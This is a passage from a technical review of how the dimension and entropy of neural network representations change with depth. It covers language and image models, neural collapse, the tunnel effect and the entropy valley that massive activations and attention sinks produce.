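The brightness explanation does not easily explain these results. If the early layers only removed irrelevant variation from individual words, shuffled text should show much of the same rise. Cheng and colleagues instead link the rise to linguistic processing, in which the model combines words into richer descriptions of the sequence. Both explanations may be right, the first for images and the second for text.

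They also compared which sequences were close together in different layers, using a measure called information imbalance. The measure takes each point's nearest neighbour in one layer and finds that neighbour's rank by distance in another. The imbalance is the average rank divided by half the number of points. It is near 0 if neighbours stay close and near 1 if the two layers are unrelated. With 10,000 points, an average rank of 50 gives an imbalance of 0.01.

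Around the peak, the nearest neighbours poorly predicted which sequences had been close in the first layer, but they did predict which sequences were close at the peaks of other models. This agreement is good evidence that the extra dimensions carry information about the text, because unrelated noise in two models would not produce the same neighbours. Some layers outside the peaks also agreed across models, so agreement is not unique to high-dimensional layers.

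Models with lower prediction error tended to have peaks that started earlier (correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). They also tended to have higher peaks, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Both correlations use 15 combinations of model and text source, which come from only five models. OPT's peak starts about ten layers later than the others, so it may have a large influence on the result for onset.

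Cheng and colleagues also report that simple classifiers first do well on tests of grammar and meaning in layers around the peak in dimension, whereas Valeriani and colleagues link information about grammar and meaning to the low-dimensional layers after the peak.

### How the peak develops in training

Cheng and colleagues compared saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training and found that the estimated dimension grew in every layer as training went on, and that the peak became more pronounced. Among Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the larger models had higher peaks.

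During training, the protein and image models expanded first and compressed later. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, a peak in dimension had formed in the early layers after 10,000 steps, while the rest of the curve still looked much like that of an untrained model. Over the next 20,000 steps, the dimension of the middle layers dropped substantially and that of the last layers rose towards the value at the input. The curve changed only slightly over the remaining 470,000 steps.

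In the largest Image GPT model, the curve of dimension across layers was flat at the start of training. The first peak appeared within about the first 130,000 of a million training steps. The minimum after that peak then deepened, and the second peak formed later in training.

The late compression is compatible with Jacot's account, in which weight decay slowly removes surplus dimensions after the network has fitted its data. But Valeriani and colleagues used checkpoints from existing training runs and could not vary the weight decay, so its effect on the compression is unknown. Pythia fits the account less well, because the dimension of its representations grew at every depth.

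### Predicting brain responses

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, asked whether the layers whose representations have the highest dimension also best predict activity in the human brain. They used data from three people who listened to 20 hours of podcast stories during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. For each layer of a language model, they fitted a linear map from the layer's vectors for the words in the stories to the response in each small volume of the brain. They then tested how well the map predicted the responses.

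Intermediate layers gave the best brain predictions and the highest estimates of dimension. The table gives the average correlation across layers between dimension and prediction accuracy. The PCA count here is the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance.

| Measure of dimension | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gride | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
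| PCA count | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The bottleneck theory's main prediction is about linear dimension, so the PCA results matter to the dispute. They suggest that the middle layers of these models have a high linear dimension as well as a high intrinsic dimension. The participation ratio also indicates a high linear dimension for OPT, but not for Pythia. It gives more weight to the directions with the most variance, whereas a PCA count with a 99% threshold includes many directions with little variance.

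Cheng and Antonello propose that language models first build up a description of the text and then narrow it down to a prediction of the next word. They trained a separate linear readout at each layer of OPT-1.3B to predict the next word. The readouts' error began to fall sharply at layer 17, which was also the layer that best predicted brain activity. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

Any two curves that rise and fall once around the same depth will correlate strongly, so the correlations alone are weak evidence of a connection. A better test is how the curves change during training. Across nine saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, the dimension peak moved before settling at layer 13, where the accuracy of the brain predictions also came to peak. A peak fixed by the model's design would not move. Dimension and prediction accuracy also grew at similar rates over training, with an overall correlation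 of 0.94, though many properties of a model improve together as it learns.

Cheng and Antonello caution that similarity between a model and the brain does not show how the brain works, and that two model families are too few for a general conclusion.

### Measurements from 2026

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of representations in six smaller language models, using both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel. Each estimate used the vectors of every token in a set of Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 per layer.

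| Model | Coordinates | Layers | TwoNN peak | Maximum-likelihood peak | Maximum-likelihood, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 12 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 48 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

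Dimension peaks in the middle layers of all six models. Mabrok calls this profile an "hourglass", although the profile is widest in the middle. The peak TwoNN estimate is between 19 and 22 in every model, even though the widest models have more than twice as many coordinates as the narrowest.

This consistency may arise partly because TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions, which would bring different values closer together. The maximum-likelihood peaks vary more, from 23 to 30, and are higher in the larger model of each family. Valeriani and colleagues also found that peaks grow with model size.

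The theorems in Mabrok's paper concern how finely a limited vocabulary can divide a continuous space of meanings. They assume that the representations lie on a low-dimensional surface, and they do not imply that its dimension peaks partway through the network.

A single curve for all tokens can hide differences between kinds of word. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension separately for each part of speech. They used 539 English documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words and treated the tokens of each document as one cloud of points. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, in which each token can draw only on earlier words, and ModernBERT and BigBird, in which it can also draw on later ones.

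Their method counts a token's neighbours within two distances, one a fixed fraction of the other. If halving the distance reduces the average count from 64 to 8, the dimension is 3, because halving the radius of a three-dimensional ball divides its volume by 8. Vallisa and colleagues averaged the counts over the tokens of one part of speech, but included neighbours from every part of speech.

In general, the dimension of function words, such as "the", "she" and "of", rose and fell earlier than that of nouns, verbs and other content words. In Gemma, the dimension of function words, verbs and adverbs peaked at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while that of nouns and adjectives peaked later. In Llama, dimension peaked as early as layer 4 for prepositions, at layer 9 for pronouns, adverbs and words such as "the", and at layer 15 for all parts of speech.

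BigBird was a partial exception. The dimension of its representations of pronouns, proper nouns and words such as "the" fell through the first half of the network, then rose to a peak at layer 13, where the other parts of speech also peaked.

To test how distinctive these profiles are, Vallisa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell function words from content words. It received only a token's estimated dimension at each layer of the four models and classified 85% of tokens correctly. When they shuffled each token's measurements, including its information imbalance, accuracy fell to 59%.

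Vallisa and colleagues suggest that function words need many dimensions while the model computes which other words they relate to, and fewer afterwards. The classifier shows that the profiles differ, but it does not test this explanation. English also uses separate words for many grammatical relations that other languages mark with word endings, so the timing could differ in those languages.

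## The view that classifiers compress all the way to the output

In image classifiers, the estimated intrinsic dimension usually falls from its peak through to the last hidden layer. Linear measures of dimension fall too, and late in training, images of the same class have nearly the same representation. On this view, a classifier's representations remain low-dimensional up to the output, with no expansion at the end.

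### Neural collapse

Classifiers often reach zero error on their training images long before training stops. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens in the last hidden layer after that point. They trained three kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, all with weight decay. As the loss kept falling, four changes occurred together:

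1. The representations of each class gathered around their average, until the variation within a class was negligible.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The rows of the last weight matrix, one per class, lined up with the class averages.
4. The network came to choose whichever class had the nearest average.

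They named this process neural collapse. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* notes that later researchers observed the first change in intermediate layers as well.

The evidence for collapse comes from training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that test images did not collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Papyan and colleagues had seen accuracy on new images improve as collapse progressed, but the 2022 paper describes several settings in which stronger collapse coincided with worse performance.

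### Why ten classes span nine dimensions

Suppose C class averages, measured from the overall average, all have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between any two is c. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. The sum is zero because the vectors are measured from their own average, so c = −1/(C − 1). Equal angles between the vectors can't be any wider, because a smaller c would make the squared length negative.

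Since the vectors add up to zero, each one is minus the sum of the others, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. Because the angles between them are equal, they span exactly C − 1. Two classes lie at the ends of a line segment, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. The centred cloud has nine nonzero singular values, all equal, so its participation ratio is 9 and its matrix-based entropy is log 9, or 2.20 nats. If the network trains on squared error and has no constants b, the class averages become perpendicular instead and span ten dimensions.

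A fully collapsed cloud has an intrinsic dimension of zero, because it consists of ten separate points. Real networks only approach this state. TwoNN estimates dimension from ratios of distances, which do not change when every class shrinks by the same factor, so a nearly collapsed layer can still have an estimated dimension well above zero.

### The tunnel effect

Neural collapse describes the last hidden layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) examined how far back the compression reaches. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's representations. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and then levelled off. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers after that point the tunnel, which starts at the first layer where a probe reaches 95% (or, more strictly, 98%) of the network's final accuracy.

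| Network | Dataset | Tunnel starts (95%) | Tunnel starts (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 12 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |

The perceptron is a fully connected network with 1,024 units per layer, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. ResNet-34 has a much shorter tunnel than the other two networks, and where the tunnel starts on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the threshold.

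In the perceptron and VGG-19, the rank of the representations fell to about ten, the number of classes. In VGG-19, the spread within each class shrank through the tunnel while the class averages moved apart. The rank in ResNet-34 stayed higher and jumped at layer 29, near the end of the network. The jump disappeared when Masarczyk and colleagues removed the skip connections.

They counted a direction only if its variance was at least a thousandth of the largest, or its standard deviation at least about 3% of the largest. As the classes move apart, the largest variance grows, and so does this threshold. The rank can therefore fall to ten while some variation remains within each class.

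Making the perceptron deeper lengthened the tunnel but did not change where it began. Extra layers similarly lengthened the low-rank stretch in Jacot's experiments.

The role of weight decay is less clear. The perceptron's representations compressed without it. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps. With the settings used, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by less than 1% in that time. The bias of the cross-entropy loss towards low representation cost does not explain such an early fall either, since it acts mainly after a network has fitted its examples.

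### Compression from layer to layer

The tunnel's layers need not be nonlinear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, trained two eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10. One used ReLU throughout, and the other had three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones. In both, the rank of the representations rose from layer to layer until a linear probe could classify nearly all the training images, then fell. The linear layers compressed the representations much as the later layers of the all-ReLU network did.

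After training, a single matrix could replace the five linear layers, so they do not add to the functions the network can compute. They affect only which of those functions training finds. In a related experiment, adding linear layers to a two-layer ReLU network improved its accuracy on new images.

Wang and colleagues measure compression as the variance within classes divided by the variance between class averages. They also prove that this ratio falls by a roughly constant factor at each layer of a linear network.

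The factor follows from the way the weights share the work. Suppose the inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1, with n examples per class, and the correct output for each class is 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The product of all L weight matrices must then stretch each class direction by √n. If the layers share this equally, each one multiplies the variance between classes by n^(1/L). If each also scales the remaining directions by a small factor ε, it multiplies the variance within classes by ε². The ratio therefore changes at each layer by a factor of about

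ε² / n^(1/L).

With 64 examples per class, six layers and ε = 0.5, this is 0.25/2, so the relative spread within classes falls eightfold per layer.

The theorem assumes that inputs are nearly perpendicular and have more coordinates than there are examples. CIFAR-10 does not meet the second condition because it has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. Wang and colleagues still saw a similar steady decline in networks trained on real images from ordinary starting weights.

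### How weight decay can produce collapse

A network can fit its training data without its representations collapsing. Two images of a cat may have different representations in the last hidden layer and still get the same scores if the representations differ only in directions that the last weight matrix maps to zero. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, show how weight decay removes such differences in networks that end with at least two linear layers.

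Let V be the second-to-last weight matrix and W the last. Gradient descent with weight decay gradually balances them, meaning that WᵀW = VVᵀ. V then produces only directions that W passes on to the output, and with ten outputs there can be at most ten of these. Images with the same scores must therefore have the same representation. Balancing takes much longer than fitting the data, and weaker weight decay makes it take even longer.

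Adding linear layers also brings the class averages closer to being perpendicular and equally long, which they become as the difference in how much each layer stretches different directions disappears. If the linear layers together stretch one direction 16 times as much as another, each layer does so by a factor of 2 when there are four balanced layers, and by a factor of about 1.41 when there are eight.

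This was the first proof of collapse for gradient descent on a whole network, but its conditions are strict. The first layer needs at least as many units as there are training images, which means 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the starting weights must satisfy an inequality. In experiments, Jacot and colleagues also found collapse in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

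### When weight decay favours fewer dimensions than collapse

Weight decay can also work against neural collapse. In a deep network without skip connections, every layer that carries ten directions adds about ten units to the squared weights, so a solution with fewer directions may have a lower penalty. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* that such solutions exist in a simplified model. The model includes only the last few layers and treats the representations entering them as free variables with their own penalty.

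For ten classes, their solution matches each class to one of the ten pairs that five items can form. The middle layers then need only five numbers, one per item. For example, the class for items 1 and 2 has the representation (1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

The last hidden layer has one unit for each pair. The unit for items 1 and 2 adds the other three numbers and subtracts the first two. It produces −2 for its own class, 0 for the six classes that share one item with it, and 2 for the three that share none. Before ReLU, the units' values span only five directions across the ten classes. ReLU replaces −2 with 0, and this single step just before the output expands the span to ten directions, so the last weight matrix can produce the correct outputs.

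With at least three layers and ten classes, or four layers and six classes, this type of solution has a lower total loss than full collapse at every layer. The best solution still has the first property of neural collapse, that all examples of a class have the same representation in the last hidden layer, and loses only the equal spacing of the classes.

Gradient descent can find such solutions. In the simplified model with ten classes and four layers, the middle layers had ranks between 5 and 8. Súkeník and colleagues then attached five fully connected layers to a ResNet-20 and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary weight decay. The effective ranks of the class averages across those five layers were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73. The rank is lowest in the middle layer and rises slightly towards the output, which is a mild version of the bottleneck profile.

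That experiment used a weight decay of 0.08, 160 times the value Papyan and colleagues used on the same images, although the two groups used different losses. With weaker weight decay or wider layers, training often ended in full collapse, even when a lower-rank solution had a smaller total loss. Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*. They argue that collapse is common in practice because collapsed solutions are more prevalent in the loss landscape than others.

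*The Implicit Bias of Depth* explains why depth favours low rank even without weight decay. If two solutions have weight matrices of the same overall size, the one that uses fewer directions has larger weights along each, and multiplying the matrices together magnifies this difference. In the paper's model, with ten classes and a depth of 4, a solution with two equal directions has outputs about 20 times as large as those of the collapsed solution, and larger outputs lower the cross-entropy loss. In the limit of infinite depth, the best of a restricted set of solutions places the ten class averages evenly around a circle.

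The paper also describes how, early in training, while the outputs are small, strong directions grow proportionally faster than weak ones. At a depth of 3, a direction four times as strong as another grows at twice the proportional rate. This might explain the rapid fall in rank that Masarczyk and colleagues saw in VGG-19, but the analysis covers only linear layers with specially structured starting weights.

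Greater width has the opposite effect. In very wide networks with random starting weights, the first training steps strengthen all the class directions almost equally, which leads towards collapse. In experiments with fully connected layers on top of a ResNet-20, adding layers lowered the final rank and widening them generally raised it, as predicted.

### Residual networks and transformers

Skip connections can remove the conflict between collapse and low rank. A chain of residual layers can divide a change into many small steps, which lowers the total penalty on the weights because the penalty depends on their squares. For example, if the chain has to multiply a number by e², or about 7.4, the squared weights add up to about 0.49 with ten equal steps and only 0.04 with 100.

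*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) uses this effect to prove that the best solutions approach neural collapse as the network gets deeper. With enough layers, the network can move the training examples into any arrangement while adding almost nothing to the penalty. Only the penalty on the last weight matrix then matters, and full collapse minimises the combination of that penalty and the training error. In the paper's experiments on images and film reviews, networks with more blocks were closer to collapse.

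The main theorem covers networks with one linear layer in each residual block. Ordinary transformers have two such layers in the part of the block that acts on each token, and for them the result holds only if weight decay weakens as depth grows. The theorem also does not imply collapse in models trained to predict the next word, because the same text can have many continuations.

The theorem also doesn't explain long tunnels. It guarantees collapse in any fixed number of final layers, but not in a fixed fraction of the depth. In the proof, the network moves one training example at a time, so about half the examples are still in their original places halfway through the network.

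Results for vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, are mixed. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Ruili Feng and colleagues, who found that rank falls progressively with depth in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. But *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports that small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 keep a much higher rank with skip connections than without them. In nine-layer models without skip connections, the effective rank fell from about 40 in the first block to about 11 at its lowest. Two of the eight models reached a rank of about one and did no better than chance.

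Compression can also come late in the network. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that in transformers that make predictions from tables of data, the dimension of the representations rises, levels off and falls only near the output.

### What the bottleneck theory predicts for a classifier

A classifier with C classes has only C outputs, and its last layer is linear. If the middle layers already carry C − 1 well-separated directions, the bottleneck theory predicts no expansion. A tunnel that runs to the output is therefore consistent with the theory, as is the half-bottleneck in Wen and Jacot's digit classifier.

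But the theory does not require the bottleneck to have C − 1 dimensions. A function that passes through a single number can fit any finite training set, so a sufficiently deep network could have a much narrower middle. The loss partly determines whether it would then have to expand. Cross-entropy only requires the correct class to have the highest score. Ten points around a circle allow this, because a straight line can separate each from the other nine, so a two-dimensional representation can feed the last layer directly. Squared error requires outputs that span ten directions, so a narrower middle has to expand through a ReLU before the last layer, as in the construction with five items.

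The two views differ more about the early layers. The copying argument suggests a fast drop in rank soon after the input, but Wang and colleagues found that the rank rises first. In a very deep network, this rise could be part of the short initial stretch that the theory allows. The perceptrons support this explanation, since their tunnel starts at a fixed point. The explanation fits ResNet-34 less well, since more than half of that network comes before the tunnel.

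Classifiers are therefore a weak test of whether representations expand again before the output. A stronger test needs a network whose outputs have a higher linear dimension than the bottleneck. Wen and Jacot trained such a network, an autoencoder, on images of the digit 0, and its representations did expand in the last layers.

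## The entropy dip in language models, and how much of it one token causes

Language models are a stronger test than classifiers of whether representations expand before the output, because they score tens of thousands of possible next tokens. In many of them, matrix-based entropy dips in the middle layers and then recovers, a pattern known as a compression valley. This may be because the middle layers discard information, or because a single token's vector becomes so long that the others barely affect the measurement.

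### The case for compression

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured what they call prompt entropy. They ran a passage through a model, stacked the vectors of all its tokens at one layer into a matrix, and computed the matrix-based entropy.

Pythia-410M is a transformer that predicts the next token. On Wikipedia text, its entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. On the same text, entropy varied less in Mamba 370M, which also predicts the next token but replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, which fills in missing words and can use the words on both sides of a gap.

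Skean and colleagues attribute the entropy dip to information compression. In their view, a model that processes text from left to right filters out details in its middle layers and keeps the context it needs for prediction, while BERT processes the whole passage at once and has less need to discard information.

Some of Skean and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper valleys, and entropy in the middle layers kept falling during training. The valley also appeared in AIM, a transformer that predicts the next patch of an image. They concluded that left-to-right prediction causes the valley, whatever the type of data.

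Mamba also predicts the next token but has a much flatter curve, which counts against this conclusion. BERT also differs from Pythia in more than its training task. BERT rescales every token's vector after each update, so no vector can grow much longer than the rest. Pythia rescales only the copy that enters a layer's computations, so the vector itself can keep growing.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports the valley in newer models too. But entropy stayed roughly constant with depth in KaLM, an embedding model built from Gemma 3 in which every token can attend to later ones. This is a closer comparison than Pythia with BERT, though KaLM was also trained differently. The result suggests that left-to-right attention matters, but it doesn't suggest that compression is the reason.

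### Massive activations and attention sinks

In many transformers, a few entries of one token's vector grow to thousands of times the typical size. These massive activations usually appear on the first token, which is often a start-of-text marker. The same token also tends to be an attention sink, which receives a large share of the attention whatever the text is about.

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can see. If none of them is relevant, the head must still assign the weight, and it can always assign it to the first token. Models come to depend on the tokens that receive this spare weight, called sink tokens. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which deleting them from a model's working memory caused its performance to collapse.

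Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form and disappear:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a particular direction.
2. One or two early blocks, usually the small networks that act on each token separately, respond to that direction with extremely large values in a few fixed entries.
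3. Skip connections carry these values through the middle layers, whose own contributions to the same entries are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
4. One or a few blocks near the output add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks, two per layer. The massive activations appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72. In each of the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in a text.

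### How one long vector lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation must lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest sum of squared components that the tokens can have along any one direction. Along the first token's own direction, that token alone contributes M, so

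σ₁² ≥ M.

The other tokens may also have components in that direction, so the full bound is σ₁² ≥ M + αR, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely those tokens align with the first token.

All the squared singular values add up to M + R, so the leading direction's share is at least p = M/(M + R). For a given p, entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other directions. With r directions in total,

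H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1).

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the first of length 100 and the other 99 of length 1. Then M is 10,000, R is 99 and p is 0.990. The three terms are about 0.010, 0.045 and 0.045, so the entropy is at most about 0.10 nats. If all 100 tokens had length 1, the entropy could reach log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

In the table's two extreme cases, the other 99 tokens are either all perpendicular to each other or all along a single line. The first token is perpendicular to the rest in both cases.

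| Length of first token | Entropy, others fully spread (nats) | Entropy, others on one line (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.605 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 2.979 | 0.693 |
| 30 | 0.778 | 0.323 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 |

The entropy clearly separates the two cases when every token has length 1, but it is close to zero in both when the first token has length 100. Low entropy in the valley can therefore occur whether the ordinary tokens have collapsed onto a line or have not compressed at all.

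### Evidence from trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, attention sinks and the length of the first token's vector in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. In the early layers, the first token's vector typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and entropy fell at the same point. Results were very similar for code, web text and harder mathematics. The researchers also found the pattern in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but tested each on only one prompt.

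Across the six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, with a spread of 0.18 between models. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its first token's vector is already very long in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate. In a model where the length jumps only once or twice, a few layers can account for most of the correlation, so this figure mainly confirms that entropy drops where the length jumps.

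The bound is stronger evidence because, in Pythia 410M, it nearly equalled the measured entropy in the layers with massive activations. The alignment term αR was small compared with M, so the norm of the first token's representation accounted for almost all of the drop in entropy.

Gemma 7B's token vectors are all long at the input, and its early layers reach the same state by shortening every vector except the first. This still lowers the entropy, because the bound depends on the ratio of M to R rather than on M alone.

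In the Pythia models, the long first token, the sinks and the valley were all present by training step 1,000 of 143,000. The previous checkpoint tested was step 1, so they could have formed at any time in between. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used a single prompt for this test as well.

A similar drop occurs in a model trained on DNA. In *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026), the effective rank rises until layers 9 and 10, then falls at layer 11. The longest token vectors also grow sharply at layer 11, and the largest values increasingly occur in the first token.

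### Removing the massive activation

To test cause and effect, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the step that creates the massive activation. In Llama 3 8B, that step is the correction that the small network in the first layer adds to the first token. They set this correction to zero and left all other tokens' corrections in place.

| Llama 3 8B | Intact | Correction removed |
|---|---|---|
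| Lowest entropy (units discussed below) | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Share of heads with a sink at the first token | 85% to 100% | 0% |
| Length of first token relative to others | at least 100 times | at most 2 times |

Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the massive activation in more than one stage. Removing one stage made the entropy dip shallower, and removing all of them eliminated it. Attention sinks were less predictable, and some persisted after the entropy had recovered.

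This experiment is good evidence that the massive activation causes the valley, but it does not measure the ordinary tokens of an intact model. Without sinks, the attention heads divide their weight differently, which changes every later vector. More averaging between tokens would probably make their vectors more alike and lower the entropy, so ordinary tokens in the intact model could be more spread out than the ablation suggests.

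The units also affect the interpretation. The paper's text gives the entropies in bits and its formula includes no normalisation, but some captions call them "normalized entropy". Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) say they follow the same method in *Variable-Width Transformers*, but they divide the entropy by the logarithm of the rank to get a fraction of the maximum, between 0 and 1.

For a prompt of 200 tokens, the two readings give very different numbers of effective directions:

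| Reported value | If in bits | If a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 14 |

If the values are in bits, ablating the massive activation would leave the tokens close to a single direction, so most of the compression would remain. If they are fractions of the maximum, the ablation restores a substantial spread. The captions and the method of Wu and colleagues make the second reading more likely.

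Fourteen directions is still far fewer than 200, but the entropy uses the raw matrix, so an average vector shared by all the tokens would lower it at any depth. The evidence for a valley is that entropy falls and then recovers across layers, and the ablation removed most of that change.

### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these findings to divide a language model's depth into three phases.

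In the first fifth of the layers, attention is spread widely and tokens exchange information. This phase, called mixing, is measured by the entropy of each token's attention weights. It can be as short as one layer.

The compression phase runs from about 20% to 85% of the depth. It begins when the massive activation appears, and the mixing score drops from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4. Many heads now attend mainly to the first token. They copy values close to zero from it, so they add almost nothing to the other tokens. The number of heads that do this depends on the prompt, but the amount of early mixing hardly does.

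In the last 15% of the layers, the token vectors become more equal in length, mostly because the vectors after the first grow. The ratio of the first vector's length to that of the others falls from over 1,000 to under 10, and entropy rises again. Many heads attend to the current token or the one just before it, and the model refines its prediction of the next token.

The attention measurements are evidence that many heads stop moving information between tokens in the middle layers, but the entropy measurements do not support the claim that these layers compress the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that a few dominant directions preserve high-level context while the model discards redundant detail. However, the most dominant direction belongs to the first token, which cannot attend to later tokens, so its vector contains no information about the rest of the prompt. If every prompt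 opens with the same marker, that vector is the same for every prompt.

The middle layers may still compress the text in other ways. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point to these layers' strong results on embedding tasks as a sign that they do, but that argument needs evidence from the other tokens.

### What the other tokens show

In a measurement that largely removes the effect of length, Skean and colleagues computed entropy after each step inside a layer as well as after the whole layer. The sharp drop appeared only after the skip connection added a correction to the existing vector. At earlier steps, including the input to attention, entropy often fell only mildly.

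They interpret this as a sign that skip connections filter out noise. Massive activations in the first token are a simpler explanation. Before attention, the model rescales the token vectors to similar lengths, so the first token no longer outweighs the others. The dip is much shallower after this rescaling, which suggests that most of it comes from differences in length. The mild dip that remains could come from compression of the ordinary tokens.

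When Skean and colleagues replaced more of a prompt's tokens with repeats, entropy in the middle layers fell further. Repetition can make the vectors of ordinary tokens more alike, so their directions have some effect on the measurement. But the first token's long vector could still cause most of the dip, because the small share of entropy that comes from the other tokens also shrinks when their vectors span fewer directions.

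*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports a different pattern in Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The covariance between different tokens rises with depth and their effective rank falls, most clearly in the late layers. If ordinary tokens are becoming more alike, this happens in the layers where the entropy dip should be ending. However, covariance also rises when vectors get longer, and the vectors of ordinary tokens do get longer in the later layers.

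Rizwan and colleagues found another change that a single token could not produce. They trained linear probes to identify each input token from its vector at a given layer. The probes did worst around the middle of the network and partly recovered later. Ordinary tokens therefore change in these layers, but not necessarily by losing dimensions. Signals about wording and meaning also weakened at mid-depth in KaLM, whose entropy stayed roughly constant.

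### Models without massive activations

If one long vector causes the entropy dip, models trained without massive activations should not have one. Sun and colleagues trained several such models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. The table below includes perplexity, which measures the error in predicting the next token (lower is better).

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
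|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

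The gates are adjustable factors between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token and let a head reduce its output, so the head no longer needs a sink to do this. The other designs kept their sinks but had much smaller activations, so a sink does not require a massive activation. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a modified attention mask, which strengthened the sink but made the token vectors much shorter.

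These models perform well, which shows that good prediction does not require massive activations. If the valley consists mainly of a massive activation, good prediction does not require the valley either. Sun and colleagues measured attention and activations, not entropy, so they did not test this directly. An activation of 200 might also be large enough to dominate the entropy, depending on the lengths of the other tokens' vectors.

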